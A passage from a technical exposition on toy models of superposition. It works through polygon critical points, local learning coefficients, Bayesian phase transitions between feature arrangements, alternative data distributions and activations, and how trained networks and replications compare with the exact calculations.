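Without a bias, the best vectors are shorter than 1, because shortening them is the only way to reduce the leaks. The last row comes from the exact loss that Chen and colleagues derive. The overlap between neighbours there is 0.423, and the bias cancels only two thirds of it, so a feature leaks once its value exceeds about 0.67. These leaks are small, and in return the weaker bias loses only feature values below 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the complete cut-off.

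### The loss for any arrangement

Chen and colleagues study data in which every input has exactly one active feature, chosen at random from the n features, with its value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They evaluate the integrals above for any weights and biases, removing the ReLU as McGrath does.

For output i, q denotes ‖Wᵢ‖², b its bias, and o its overlap Wᵢ·Wⱼ with another feature j. The next table lists each integral multiplied by 3 to clear the factors of 1/3.

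| Case | Error when feature i is active | Leak from feature j |
|---|---|---|
| b ≤ 0 | (1 − q)² − 3(1 − q)b + 3b² + b³/q² + b³/q | (o + b)³/o if o > −b, otherwise 0 |
| b ≤ 0 and q < −b | 1 | as above |
| b > 0 | (1 − q)² − 3(1 − q)b + 3b² | −b³/o if o < −b, otherwise o² + 3ob + 3b² |

Chen and colleagues write H for the sum of these terms over all outputs, and the expected loss is H/(3n). Each feature is active with probability 1/n in their data, so replacing 1/n with p gives a loss of pH/3 in the sparse limit of the original model. For the best pentagon, the first column gives 0.0342 per feature and each of the two neighbours adds 0.0066. Over five features, this gives H ≈ 0.237, or a loss of 0.079p.

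Because the simplified data leave out empty inputs, a dropped feature can have a positive bias of 1/(2n), equal to its mean. In the original model the mean is p/2, which goes to zero in the sparse limit. Codes that output a mean of 1/(2n) for dropped features are therefore an artefact of the simplified data, but they matter in the experiments below.

### Regular polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues prove that regular polygons, which they call k-gons, are critical points of this loss in two dimensions. In a regular polygon every feature has the same surroundings, so the loss has the same slope with respect to every angle between neighbours. The angles must add up to 360°, so when one grows, others shrink by the same total, and the effects on the loss cancel to first order. The slopes with respect to length and bias must also be zero. This gives two polynomial equations in two unknowns,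 which they solved by computer.

| Polygon | Length | Bias | Loss from its features | Increase from the last feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 | 0.079p | 0.079p |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 | 0.289p | 0.210p |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 | 0.583p | 0.294p |
| Octagon | 1.550 | −1.291 | 0.924p | 0.341p |

Leaving out a feature adds 0.333p to the loss. Including it as another vertex of the polygon adds less than this up to the seventh feature, but slightly more for the eighth. With eight features, a heptagon that leaves one out has a loss of 0.916p, compared with 0.924p for the octagon.

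The partial cut-off is essential for the larger polygons. If the bias removed every leak, a polygon with k corners would have a loss of k·cos²(360°/k)·p/3. For a hexagon this is 0.5p, slightly more than the 0.492p for a pentagon that also has every leak removed and drops the sixth feature. With the best biases, the hexagon's loss is 0.289p, compared with 0.412p for the pentagon and dropped feature.

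Chen and colleagues kept finding solutions when the number of corners was a multiple of four. For other numbers above eight, they found none up to 203 and conjecture that none exist. But their search only covered solutions in which the bias leaves some interference from every positive overlap. If the bias can remove all interference between second neighbours, which are 80° apart in a nonagon, the same equations have a solution with a squared length of about 2.62 and a bias of −1.54. Its loss is 1.29p, higher than the 1.25p from a heptagon with two features dropped.

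These comparisons cover only regular polygons, and Chen and colleagues describe their classification of critical points as partial. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a more general reason to expect even spacing. It proves that if the features' dimensionalities add up to the rank of the weight matrix, as they roughly do in trained models, the features separate into groups that each form a tight frame. In a tight frame, the squared projections of the vectors add up to the same total along every direction of the space they span. Every regular polygon has this property, so the theorem does not determine how many corners the polygon should have.

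### Which polygons are minima

When there are as many features as corners, the polygons with five to eight corners are non-degenerate local minima. The loss rises in every direction except rotation of the whole polygon, which leaves the loss unchanged.

With more features than corners, the polygon is still a local minimum, but a degenerate one. For example, a pentagon can have a sixth feature with a very short vector and a negative bias. The output for the sixth feature is zero on every input, and stays zero if its vector or bias changes slightly. The sixth feature also does not affect the other five outputs, because their negative biases cut off small overlaps. The loss is therefore flat in three more directions, two for the vector and one for the bias.

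Training can also get stuck when a feature is silent. The hexagon's loss is 30% lower than the pentagon's, but the gradient at the pentagon is zero, so gradient descent stays there and does not learn to represent the sixth feature.

The square needs separate treatment because the loss has seams there. Chen and colleagues prove that many variants of the square are also critical points, including some with silent corners or with positive biases on dropped features. For six features, they list 18 families of critical points, 15 of which are squares or variants of squares.

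### The local learning coefficient

The pentagon with a silent sixth feature has a higher loss than the hexagon, but many more settings of the weights produce it. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this difference. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can compute the same function.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, defines λ in terms of volume. Near a solution, the set of weights with loss within ε of the solution's has a volume that shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so the loss is flat around the solution.

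For an ordinary bowl in two dimensions, the region where the loss is within ε of its minimum is a disc with a radius proportional to √ε, so its area is proportional to ε and λ = 1. If the loss is flat in one of the two directions, the region is a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and λ = 1/2. Each curved direction therefore adds 1/2 to λ, and a flat direction adds nothing.

This rule is enough to find λ for the pentagon and the hexagon. A model with six features in two dimensions has 18 parameters, 12 weights and six biases. At the hexagon, rotation is the only flat direction, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon with a silent sixth feature, three more directions are flat, so λ = 14/2 = 7. If the sixth feature instead has a positive bias, its output is no longer silent. Those three directions are then curved, and λ is again 8.5.

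The square does not fit the rule, because its curvature depends on the direction of approach. For four features, Chen and colleagues find values of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 from different directions. For six features, they have only numerical estimates.

### How more data changes the favoured polygon

A Bayesian posterior assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and biases. This probability is proportional to a prior, here a normal distribution that favours small values, times a factor that falls exponentially with the loss on N training examples.

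The probability of the region around a solution depends on both its loss L and its λ. Weights whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/N have negligible probability. What remains is a factor e^(−NL) times the volume of weights within about 1/N of the minimum, which is proportional to N^(−λ). The negative logarithm of the region's probability, called its free energy, is therefore approximately

F ≈ NL + λ log N + constant

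and the posterior favours the region where F is lowest. With few examples, the λ term and the constant can outweigh a difference in loss, so a flatter solution can win. As N grows, NL grows faster than log N, and eventually the solution with the lowest loss wins.

| Code for six features | Loss L | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Square, two features silent | 0.1111 | about 5.3 (estimated) |
| Pentagon, sixth feature silent | 0.0687 | 7 |
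| Pentagon, sixth feature output at its mean | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

To compare the silent pentagon with the hexagon, Chen and colleagues estimate the constant from the prior alone. The hexagon has longer vectors and larger biases, which gives it a penalty of 6.38, compared with 3.62 for the pentagon. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055N = 1.5 log N + 2.75

which gives N ≈ 601. The prior matters here, since leaving out its term would lower the prediction to about 445. By the same formula, the pentagon is about 170 times as probable as the hexagon at N = 300, and at N = 1,000 the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon.

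They tested the prediction with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws settings of the weights in proportion to their posterior probability. At each N they generated ten datasets. For each dataset they ran six chains of 5,000 steps from random starting points and kept every tenth step. They classified each sample by the number of corners in the outline of its vectors and the number of positive biases. The most common code changed from a pentagon to a hexagon between N = 600 and N = 700.

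That is close to the prediction, but the agreement depends on the sampler having left out a factor of ½. The paper's probability model includes this factor in front of the squared error, but the loss used for the prediction doesn't. Including it would move the predicted change to about N = 1,300.

The method also has limits at small and large N. Below N = 400, many samples were far from any known critical point, and the classification became unreliable. At N = 4,000, most chains started near the pentagon with a positive sixth bias and rarely left it, so the share of hexagons depended mostly on where the chains had started.

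Versions with fewer features behaved as expected. With four features, the square dominated the posterior at every N because it has zero loss on these data. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon as N increased.

### What gradient descent does

Chen and colleagues then trained the six-feature model by stochastic gradient descent, updating the weights on batches of 20 examples. They made 4,500 passes through 1,000 training examples. Every run started close to a square or one of its variants so that it would begin near a high-loss critical point.

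The loss typically stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly to another level. About a quarter of the 30 runs had at least one such drop, and every level matched a known critical point. The longest sequence listed goes from a square with one silent corner (loss 0.153) to a full square (0.104), then a pentagon (0.069), and finally a pentagon with a positive sixth bias (0.062).

A second experiment used 400 runs that started from samples of the posterior at N = 100. Most of these runs also spent long periods at the same levels, so the levels do not depend on starting from a square.

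At each jump the loss fell and the estimated λ rose. As N grows, the posterior also shifts to codes with lower loss and higher λ. Chen and colleagues propose that every jump in training has a corresponding change in the posterior, and call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their free-energy curves support it for all but two of the observed jumps, for which the evidence is inconclusive.

A change in the posterior need not occur in training. The change from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest one in the posterior, but it did not occur in any training run. This would be expected if the sixth feature is silent, because its gradient is then zero and gradient descent cannot change it. A posterior sampler can still reach the hexagon by chance.

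The estimates of λ come from another random sampling procedure and are rough. When Chen and colleagues tuned the procedure separately for each group of solutions, they obtained 7.7 for the silent pentagon, whose exact value is 7, and 9.0 for the hexagon, whose exact value is 8.5. For the pentagon with a positive sixth bias they obtained 9.9, although its exact value is also 8.5. For estimates during training they used one fixed setting, which sometimes produced impossible negative values at the flattest solutions.

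Lakkapragada tested whether free energy also predicts how long a jump takes. The hypothesis came from chemistry, where reaction rates depend exponentially on energy. In 60 trained toy models, the fitted relationship sloped in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and a cruder method of detecting the jumps reversed the slope. Lakkapragada judged the result inconclusive.

Neubauer and Assis say they reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues but give no figures for the reproduction. Their own experiments also use six features in two dimensions, but an active feature always has the value 1. A hexagon with vectors of length √2 and biases of −1 then makes no error when one feature is active. The active feature's output is 2 − 1 = 1, and each neighbour's is 1 − 1 = 0.

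They describe this hexagon as the global minimum and note that it differs from the one Chen and colleagues analysed. The difference comes from the data. With values uniform between 0 and 1, their hexagon has a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.048 for the hexagon in the table.

Neubauer and Assis trained 4,000 models at ten levels of sparsity, half starting from their hexagon and half from squares with random noise. At sparsities of 0.964 and above, the best codes were hexagons, but runs that started from squares seldom reached them. Many of those runs ended with silent features, which Neubauer and Assis consider the main reason the runs from squares had a higher average loss. This fits the zero-gradient explanation, although a few extra runs suggested that larger training steps would produce hexagons more often.

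The best codes had fewer corners when collisions were more common. At a sparsity of 0.938 the best code was a pentagon with one axis of symmetry, and at 0.811 it was one of several four-cornered shapes.

### From a pentagon to two pairs

So far all features have been equally common. Elhage and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a model with five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature was active with probability 0.05, the trained model formed a regular pentagon, as the calculation for the sparse limit predicts. They then varied this probability for one feature and kept the other four at 0.05.

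The other four features moved away from one feature when it became more common, and towards it when it became rarer, which stretched the pentagon. This follows from the loss formula. A feature that is seldom active seldom leaks onto its neighbours, and errors in its own value matter less. Moving the other four closer to it therefore adds little to the loss and leaves more space between those four.

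The pentagon collapsed when the rare feature's activity was below a certain level. That feature's vector shrank to zero, and the other four vectors formed two antipodal pairs at right angles.

We can estimate where this should happen in the sparse limit. Let the rare feature be active r times as often as each of the others. A regular pentagon with its best length and bias has a loss of 0.0158p for each ordinary feature and r times as much for the rare one, for a total of 0.0158(4 + r)p. Two pairs lose only the rare feature, which gives a loss of rp/3. The losses are equal at r ≈ 0.2, and below that the two pairs have a lower loss than the regular pentagon. Stretching the pentagon lowers its loss, so the true crossing in this limit must be at a smaller r. At an activity of 0.05, collisions also shift the crossing.

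Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of many trained models against the rare feature's activity. The losses fell on two curves, one for each geometry, which crossed at the collapse. This confirmed that each arrangement has the lower loss on one side of the collapse, so the best code jumps from one arrangement to the other, as in a first-order transition.

Training in two dimensions often missed the best solution, so they fitted each model several times. The rejected fits made both curves visible by showing each geometry's loss on the side of the crossing where it was no longer the best.

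## Solvable versions with other data, readouts and targets

The calculations so far assume active values that are uniform between 0 and 1, a ReLU readout, and a network that must reconstruct its input. Changing one of these assumptions changes several results, and some variants are just as easy to solve.

### Other distributions of active values

Suppose an active feature has a value v from any distribution without negative values, and let v′ be a second, independent value from the same distribution. Without a bias, W = [1, 0] still loses all of feature 2 whenever that feature is active, which costs I·p·E[v²]. In the antipodal pair, a collision still leaves both outputs too low by the smaller value, which costs (1 + I)p²·E[min(v, v′)²]. For I ≤ 1, the pair therefore has the lower loss when p is below

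p* = I·E[v²] / ((1 + I)·E[min(v, v′)²])

Only the ratio of the two mean squares matters, so doubling every value has no effect here. For uniform values the ratio is 2, which gives the earlier threshold. If an active feature always has the value 1, the ratio is 1, the lowest possible, and the threshold at equal importance falls from 1 to 1/2, as in the worked example of Shi and colleagues.

The last column of the table lets the model output a dropped feature's mean, which adds I·E[v]² to the denominator of p*.

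| Active values | E[v²] / E[min²] | Pair wins, I = 1 | Pair wins, I = 0.1 | I = 1, mean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | p < 0.5 | p < 0.091 | p < 0.333 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 1.27 | p < 0.636 | p < 0.116 | p < 0.394 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 2 | p < 1 | p < 0.182 | p < 0.571 |
| Exponential | 4 | Every p | p < 0.364 | p < 1 |

Pairing does better when the values vary more, because two large values then rarely occur together. With exponential values and no biases, pairing beats dropping a feature even if both features are always active (p = 1), provided I is above 1/3. In this comparison, a long tail can replace the sparsity that Elhage and colleagues concluded superposition requires, because a feature that is usually small and occasionally large behaves much like one that is usually zero. If the model can output a dropped feature's mean, pairing loses its advantage at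 p = 1, and the two codes tie there at equal importance.

The derivation uses independence only to set the probability of a collision at p². If each feature is still active with probability p, but is active with probability c when the other is, collisions have probability pc and the same steps give the condition c < p*. Two equally important on-or-off features should therefore form a pair if each is absent more than half the time that the other is present, however common they are overall.

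### What changes when values are only on or off

On-or-off features also change the best weights. In the pair [1, −1], two active features cancel, so h = 0 and the model loses both. Slightly unequal lengths leave a remainder that lets the readout partly reconstruct one of them. At p = 0.3 and equal importance, weights of [1.1, −0.9] lower the loss from 0.18 to 0.162. The gain is proportional to the difference in length and the added error to its square, so a small difference always helps. With uniform values, the best pair has equal lengths.

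The shared-direction code has loss p − p² on these data. If we minimise over both weights, its loss equals that of the opposite-sign code at p ≈ 0.366, or S ≈ 0.634, where the best opposite-sign weights are about [1.12, −0.86]. For uniform values the losses cross at S* ≈ 0.418, so the crossing point depends on the data as well as the network.

In two dimensions, a regular polygon can hold any number N ≥ 5 of features with constant values and recover each one exactly when it is active alone. The features sit at equal angles θ = 360°/N, with squared length 1/(1 − cos θ) and bias −cos θ/(1 − cos θ). A single active feature then produces exactly 1 at its own output and exactly 0 at its neighbours', and the ReLU removes everything further away. The hexagon of Neubauer and Assis is the case N = 6. For uniform values, the regular heptagon was the largest polygon worth using, because one bias cannot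 suit both large and small values. With constant values, only collisions limit N, and they do more damage as the vectors grow longer.

Constant values are therefore the worst case for the pair but the best case for a large polygon. Much larger networks resemble the polygon in this respect. For a wide layer that represents every feature, Guo and colleagues approximate the loss per feature as 2σ²p²(n/m)·log(1/p), where σ² is the variance of the active values. This leading term is zero when the active values are constant.

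### How much a linear readout can recover

Shi and colleagues found that a linear readout of h = x₁ − x₂ explains only half the variance of each on-or-off feature. The same holds for any two independent features with equal variance, regardless of their sparsity or the shape of their distributions. If that variance is σ², then h has variance 2σ² and its covariance with x₁ is σ², so their squared correlation is σ⁴/(σ² × 2σ²) = 1/2.

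For on-or-off features with p = 0.1, the best linear estimate of x₁ is 0.1 + h/2. It returns 0.6 when only feature 1 is on, −0.4 when only feature 2 is on, and 0.1 when both or neither feature is on. Its mean squared error is 0.045, half the variance of x₁ (0.09), compared with 0.01 for the ReLU readout.

With unequal weights w₁ and w₂, the explained fractions of the two features' variances are w₁²/(w₁² + w₂²) and w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²), which still add up to 1. A linear readout can therefore split one dimension between two independent features, but it cannot explain more than one feature's worth of variance in total.

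Researchers often test whether a network represents a feature by fitting a linear probe, a linear readout trained to predict that feature. Shi and colleagues warn that a low score may not mean the feature is absent, since the pair in this example scores one half with a linear probe and close to 1 with a ReLU.

The cap does not apply to correlated features. If two features with equal variance have correlation ρ, the best linear estimate from their sum explains (1 + ρ)/2 of each feature's variance, and the best linear estimate from their difference explains (1 − ρ)/2. Sharing a direction can therefore help when features are positively correlated, even without a nonlinearity.

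In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks on 12 features whose correlations run in a circle. The linear network laid the features out on that circle. The ReLU network did the same with fewer than six hidden dimensions, but formed antipodal pairs with six to ten. Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can avoid positive overlaps. This suggests that pairs remain useful for correlated data once there are enough dimensions for them, though one synthetic data set is not enough to establish how general the switch is.

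### Other nonlinear readouts

For two equally important uniform features stored as W = [1, −1], we can calculate exactly how much worse a ReLU does than the best possible readout, because that readout is the average value of each feature given h.

Take h > 0. Either only feature 1 is active, with x₁ = h, or both are active and x₂ lies anywhere between 0 and 1 − h with equal probability. The readout cannot tell these cases apart, so its remaining error is the variance of x₂ given h. Since x₁ = h + x₂, the error in feature 1 is the same. Adding both features and both signs of h gives the lowest loss that any decoder can reach with this code:

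L = p²/3 − p³ ∫₀¹ (1 − h)⁴/(1 − ph) dh

The first term is the loss of the plain ReLU readout. At p = 0.1 the integral lowers it from 0.00333 to 0.00313, about 6%. For sparse data, almost all the remaining error therefore comes from information lost in the hidden layer, and a more elaborate readout could reduce it only slightly. The gap is larger at p = 0.5, where the best decoder has a loss of 0.056 and the best symmetric ReLU pair with a bias has a loss of 0.076.

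In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) reach a related conclusion for networks with very many equally important features and separate weights for compression and readout. Each output receives its own signal plus many small contributions from other features, which together act like Gaussian noise. They argue that when features are sparse, replacing the ReLU with any other function of each output, or adding a step that selects among outputs, can lower the loss by at most a constant factor.

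Those networks work more like the pentagon than the antipodal pair. In one with 512 features and p = 0.045, Cowsik and colleagues found that every feature reached its own output with a weight of about 1.29 and every bias was about −0.18. For the best pentagon, these values are 1.37 and −0.28. The pair has a small positive bias because it has no positive interference to suppress.

Other nonlinearities can fail completely in one dimension. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* studies features that are symmetric around zero and a readout that raises each output to an odd power, such as the cube. With two features in one dimension, write a = w₁⁶ and c = w₂⁶. If only feature 1 is active, its own output is ax₁³ and the squared leak onto feature 2 is ac·x₁⁶. The loss from all inputs with one active feature is then proportional to

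2E[x²] − 2(a + c)E[x⁴] + (a + c)²E[x⁶]

where x is an active value. Only the sum a + c appears, so in very sparse data giving everything to one feature is as good as any way of sharing. A cube keeps the sign of its input and cannot discard negative interference as a ReLU does.

Cubing helps in wide layers because the overlaps between features can all be small there, and cubing makes them smaller. For a layer of width m, *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* proves that features without overlap can reduce the loss by order mp. With overlap, the reduction can be of order m³p if there are more than m³ features and p is below about 1/m³. Superposition can therefore still help when the nonlinearity changes, but the antipodal pair needs a readout that treats positive and negative values differently.

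### Computing a sum of squares

A network need not reconstruct its features to share neurons between them. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, mostly from Redwood Research, solve a model that computes a weighted sum of squares. With two features and one neuron, the target and the network's output are

y = Vx₁² + x₂²

ỹ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² + b

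The features are independent and can be negative, with mean 0 and variance 1. V is the relative importance of the first feature. Multiplying out the square gives the two terms the network needs, w₁²x₁² and w₂²x₂², plus an unwanted product, 2w₁w₂x₁x₂.

With n₁ = w₁², n₂ = w₂² and the best bias, the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1)[(n₁ − V)² + (n₂ − 1)²] + 4n₁n₂

Here k = E[x⁴] is the kurtosis, which measures how heavy-tailed a feature is. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and is larger when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. The last term is the loss from the unwanted product, which Scherlis and colleagues call a "hallucinated" correlation because the true target doesn't contain it.

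That product is nonzero only when both features are active, so the contrast between p and p² returns. With V = 1 and unscaled features, whose active values are uniform between −1 and 1, dropping one feature and outputting the mean of its square gives a loss of p/5 − p²/9. Sharing the neuron with W = [1, 1] gives a loss of 4p²/9, which is lower when p < 0.36. The signs of the weights affect only the sign of the product, so W = [1, −1] gives the same loss and opposite directions have no special role in this model.

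Optimising the weights extends the range in which sharing wins. Setting both derivatives of L to zero gives

n₁ = (k − 1)[(k − 1)V − 2] / [(k − 1)² − 4]

n₂ = (k − 1)[(k − 1) − 2V] / [(k − 1)² − 4]

For k > 3, both are positive when V lies between 2/(k − 1) and (k − 1)/2. Below that range the network does not represent the first feature, and above it the neuron represents only the first feature. For k ≤ 3, sharing the neuron never helps, and it represents only the more important feature.

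Sparsity enters only through k. If the active values have mean 0 and kurtosis K, mixing in zeros raises the kurtosis to K/p. For values uniform between −1 and 1, K = 9/5, so k = 9/(5p) and sharing requires p < 0.6.

| Activity p | Kurtosis k | The features share the neuron when V is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 3 or less | never |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.77 and 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.40 and 2.5 |
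| 0.1 | 18 | 0.12 and 8.5 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.057 and 17.5 |

The shape of the distribution matters in the same way as for the antipodal pair. If active values are always 1 or −1, K = 1 and sharing helps only when p < 1/3. If they are Gaussian, K = 3 and sharing helps at every p below 1.

V in the table corresponds to √I in the reconstruction model, so its values are not directly comparable with those of I. Dropping the first feature here adds (k − 1)V² to the loss, whereas dropping a feature of importance I in the reconstruction model adds an amount proportional to I.

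### Gradual sharing instead of a jump

Scherlis and colleagues describe the solution in terms of capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies. It is the same quantity that Elhage and colleagues call dimensionality. In the shared range the first feature's capacity is

C₁ = [(k − 1)V − 2] / [(k − 3)(1 + V)]

At p = 0.1 it is 0 up to V ≈ 0.12, then 0.08 at V = 0.2, 0.29 at V = 0.5, 0.5 at V = 1 and 0.71 at V = 2. It reaches 1 at V = 8.5. In the ReLU model without a bias, the second feature's weight instead jumps from nearly zero to about −0.6 or beyond when the model begins to store that feature.

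The difference comes from the shape of the two loss surfaces. For k > 3, the quadratic model's loss is a bowl in n₁ and n₂. Its single minimum moves as V changes and reaches an edge of the allowed region when one feature drops out. The minimised loss and its slope are continuous there and only the second derivative jumps, so the transition is second-order in Ehrenfest's scheme. A first-order transition needs two competing minima, which the ReLU surface has.

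Below k = 3, the bowl in the quadratic model becomes a saddle, and for V close to 1 both ways of dropping a feature are local minima. The best code switches abruptly from one to the other as V passes 1. At exactly k = 3 and V = 1, the loss depends only on n₁ + n₂, so every division of the neuron between the features is equally good. Apart from a factor of 2, this is the loss of the linear autoencoder with a bias when the features are equally important. In that autoencoder, every division remains equally good at every sparsity, whereas in the quadratic model greater sparsity favours sharing the neuron.

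Scherlis and colleagues explain the allocation in economic terms. A network should keep giving capacity to a feature until more capacity would reduce the loss further if given to another feature. Several features can each get partial capacity if returns diminish, as they do for k > 3, but the best allocation is all or nothing if returns increase. The argument applies to any model in which extra capacity never increases the loss and the network can divide capacity freely. Antipodal pairs prevent free division because each pair fills exactly one dimension.

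The optimal shapes also differ between the two models. For three equally important features and two neurons with k > 3, the quadratic model's solution gives each feature a capacity of 2/3. In a plane, vectors of equal length with these capacities form an equilateral triangle, up to reversing some of them. The triangle minimises the total squared overlap, which the quadratic loss penalises. The ReLU model with sparse features does better when two features share one dimension as a pair and the third has its own, so which shape is better depends on the activation and the task.

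### Six features and three activation functions

Scherlis and colleagues then trained both kinds of model with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). They used six features with either three or five hidden dimensions and varied the sparsity and the importance of one feature. In their own model, they changed the activation in the target as well as in the network.

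Their computing model gave diagrams of the same general shape in every case. With mildly sparse features, the varied feature jumped from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance increased. With very sparse features, its capacity rose smoothly through a range where features shared dimensions. The formula derived for squares therefore describes the other two activations at least qualitatively.

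Unlike the computing model of Scherlis and colleagues, the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues kept the varied feature's capacity close to 1/2 over a large region of its diagrams. Scherlis and colleagues attribute this to antipodal pairs. The region of sharing was also wider in the reconstruction model. With three dimensions, this model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with five dimensions or in the computing model.

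The fixed codes from the earlier sections explain why the number of dimensions matters with a ReLU. With five dimensions, giving the important feature its own leaves five features for four dimensions, which fit with a single antipodal pair. The loss is only p²/3, so the important feature should have its own dimension whenever I is above 1. With three dimensions, giving the important feature its own leaves five features for two dimensions, where at least two must overlap positively or one must be dropped. Even the best regular pentagon has a loss of 0.079p. Three antipodal pairs have a loss of (5 + I)p²/6, which is lower until I reaches roughly 0.47/p, or several dozen at p = 0.01.

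The quadratic model has no such effect because a crowded set of features never adds a loss of order p in the same way. With N features and D neurons, Scherlis and colleagues find that a feature at least (N − 1)/(D − 1) times as important as the others gets its own dimension at any sparsity. For six features, this threshold is 2.5 with three neurons and 1.25 with five. A single neuron has no such threshold, so the two-feature model's shared range keeps widening as the features become rarer.

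## How trained networks compare with the calculations

Elhage and colleagues compared their calculated phase diagrams with networks trained over the same range of importance and activity. For two features in one dimension, each point in the trained diagram averages the best nine of ten networks, all with trainable biases. Its colour shows the length of the second feature's weight and how far the first feature overlaps with it.

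The trained diagram has the same three regions as the calculated one, and Elhage and colleagues report that the weights change abruptly between regions in both. The diagrams differ most clearly at the triple point, where the three regions meet, because the borders there are sharp in the calculated diagram and blurred in the trained one.

### Why the borders blur

If McGrath's explanation is right and the minimum moves smoothly between codes in this area, intermediate weights are the best solution and not a failure of training. McGrath's surface has no biases, but the best symmetric pair with biases also shrinks gradually as the data becomes denser.

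The colours also show only part of the difference between codes. Elhage and colleagues usually measure a feature's overlap by projecting the other features onto its direction and adding the squares. With two features in one dimension, this gives w₁² for the second feature, whatever the signs of the weights.

| Code | Length of the second weight | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | 1 | 0 |
| [1, −1] | 1 | 1 |
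| [0.71, 0.71] | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| [0.71, −0.71] | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The shared-direction code and a shortened antipodal pair therefore get the same colour, which lies between the colours of the main regions. A blurred patch could represent either code or an average over runs that ended in different codes.

Training is also slow near the triple point because the competing codes have almost the same loss. At p = 0.7 and equal importance, the best symmetric pair has a loss only 2.4% below that of dropping a feature. For dense data, the ReLU hardly matters, so we can estimate the training speed from the linear model with a bias. Near [1, 0], the curvature of the loss is 8σ² in the first weight but only 2(1 − I)σ² in the second. At I = 0.9, plain gradient descent therefore removes an unwanted second weight 40 times more slowly than it corrects the first. A run that stops early would still have both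 weights, although the best code drops the second feature.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues made the same comparison for three features in two dimensions. They conclude that there is a phase change between strategies, but call this a preliminary view that misses more complex structure.

Even in sparse data, averaging over runs should blur the vertical border at I = 1, where the extra feature leaves its pair and gets its own dimension. The three features are interchangeable on this border, and each of the three possible pairings is a local minimum. If each run were equally likely to end in any of them, the extra feature would be in a pair two thirds of the time, and its average overlap would be 2/3. An equilateral triangle would give an overlap of 1/2, so an intermediate colour would not be good evidence of triangles.

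Close to the border, the worse pairing has only a slightly higher loss. At I = 0.9, pairing the extra feature with one of the others gives a loss of 0.317p², compared with 0.333p² for pairing the other two. If a run starts near the worse pairing, switching would lower its loss only slightly, and the loss may have to rise first.

### Replications

Two outside researchers reproduced these diagrams before the paper came out, and their comments appear with it. Kshitij Sachan, then a research intern at Redwood Research, replicated all the plots in the sections on demonstrating superposition and on phase changes, plus one from the geometry section. McGrath reproduced the experiments in the first two of those sections. Sachan also found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions, which Scherlis and colleagues later studied in detail. In 2024 the notebook *Toy Models of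 Superposition - Code Companion* recreated every plot in the paper.

These replications make it unlikely that a bug in the original code explains the results. They are weaker evidence that the trained networks found the best codes, because repeating a procedure also repeats its bias towards solutions that are easy to reach. Shi and colleagues define the benefit of superposition by comparing the best code of any kind with the best code that has no overlap, and an average over trained networks doesn't give either of these.

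Dani Balcells's notebook, *Even Smaller Models of Superposition*, reports individual runs of the model with two features and one dimension. Its ReLU model has trainable biases that start at zero, and the two features have equal importance. Each run used 1,000 random inputs, 800 of them for training, and the code uses a single fixed random seed.

At S = 0.8, training ended with weights of opposite signs, as the calculations predict. The notebook gives [1, −1] and [0.7, −0.7] as typical results and attributes the difference to the random starting weights. Only the first is close to the minimum. The second has the right signs, but its weights are too small in magnitude, and even with the best biases its loss is about 0.040, three times the 0.013 of the best pair.

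At S = 0, the ReLU model ended in a solution like the linear model's. According to the notebook, the ReLU model could not reach the antipodal solution there. This is true of the code that works as a switch, but with suitable biases, weights of opposite signs do about as well on dense data as weights in any other direction.

The runs use too few training inputs to test the finer predictions. At S = 0.8, only about 32 of the 800 inputs have both features active, and these collisions determine the best lengths. At S = 0, the variance of each feature in a sample of 800 typically differs from its true value by about 3%. This sampling error affects the final direction more than the ReLU does, because the ReLU hardly changes the loss on dense data.

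### What the starting signs decide

The exact surface also predicts where training should end from a given start. Take the model without biases and with equally important features, and suppose that both weights start out positive. If r is the length of W and θ its angle, so that w₁ = r cos θ and w₂ = r sin θ, the loss for weights of the same sign becomes

L = (p/3)[1 + (1 − r²)²] − (p²/4)·r²(2 − r²)·sin 2θ

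For any r below √2, the loss falls as θ approaches 45° from either side. Gradient descent with small steps therefore turns the weights away from both axes. The length cannot grow past √2, because the loss increases with r there. Any run that starts with two positive weights and a length below √2 must therefore end at r = 1 and θ = 45°, which is the shared-direction code. The same holds for two negative weights.

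At S = 0.8, for example, a run that starts at [0.6, 0.1] ends at [0.71, 0.71] with a loss of 0.057. A run that starts at [0.6, −0.1] ends at about [1.01, −1.01] with a loss of 0.013. The first run's final loss is more than four times as high, although the starting points differ only in the sign of one small weight.

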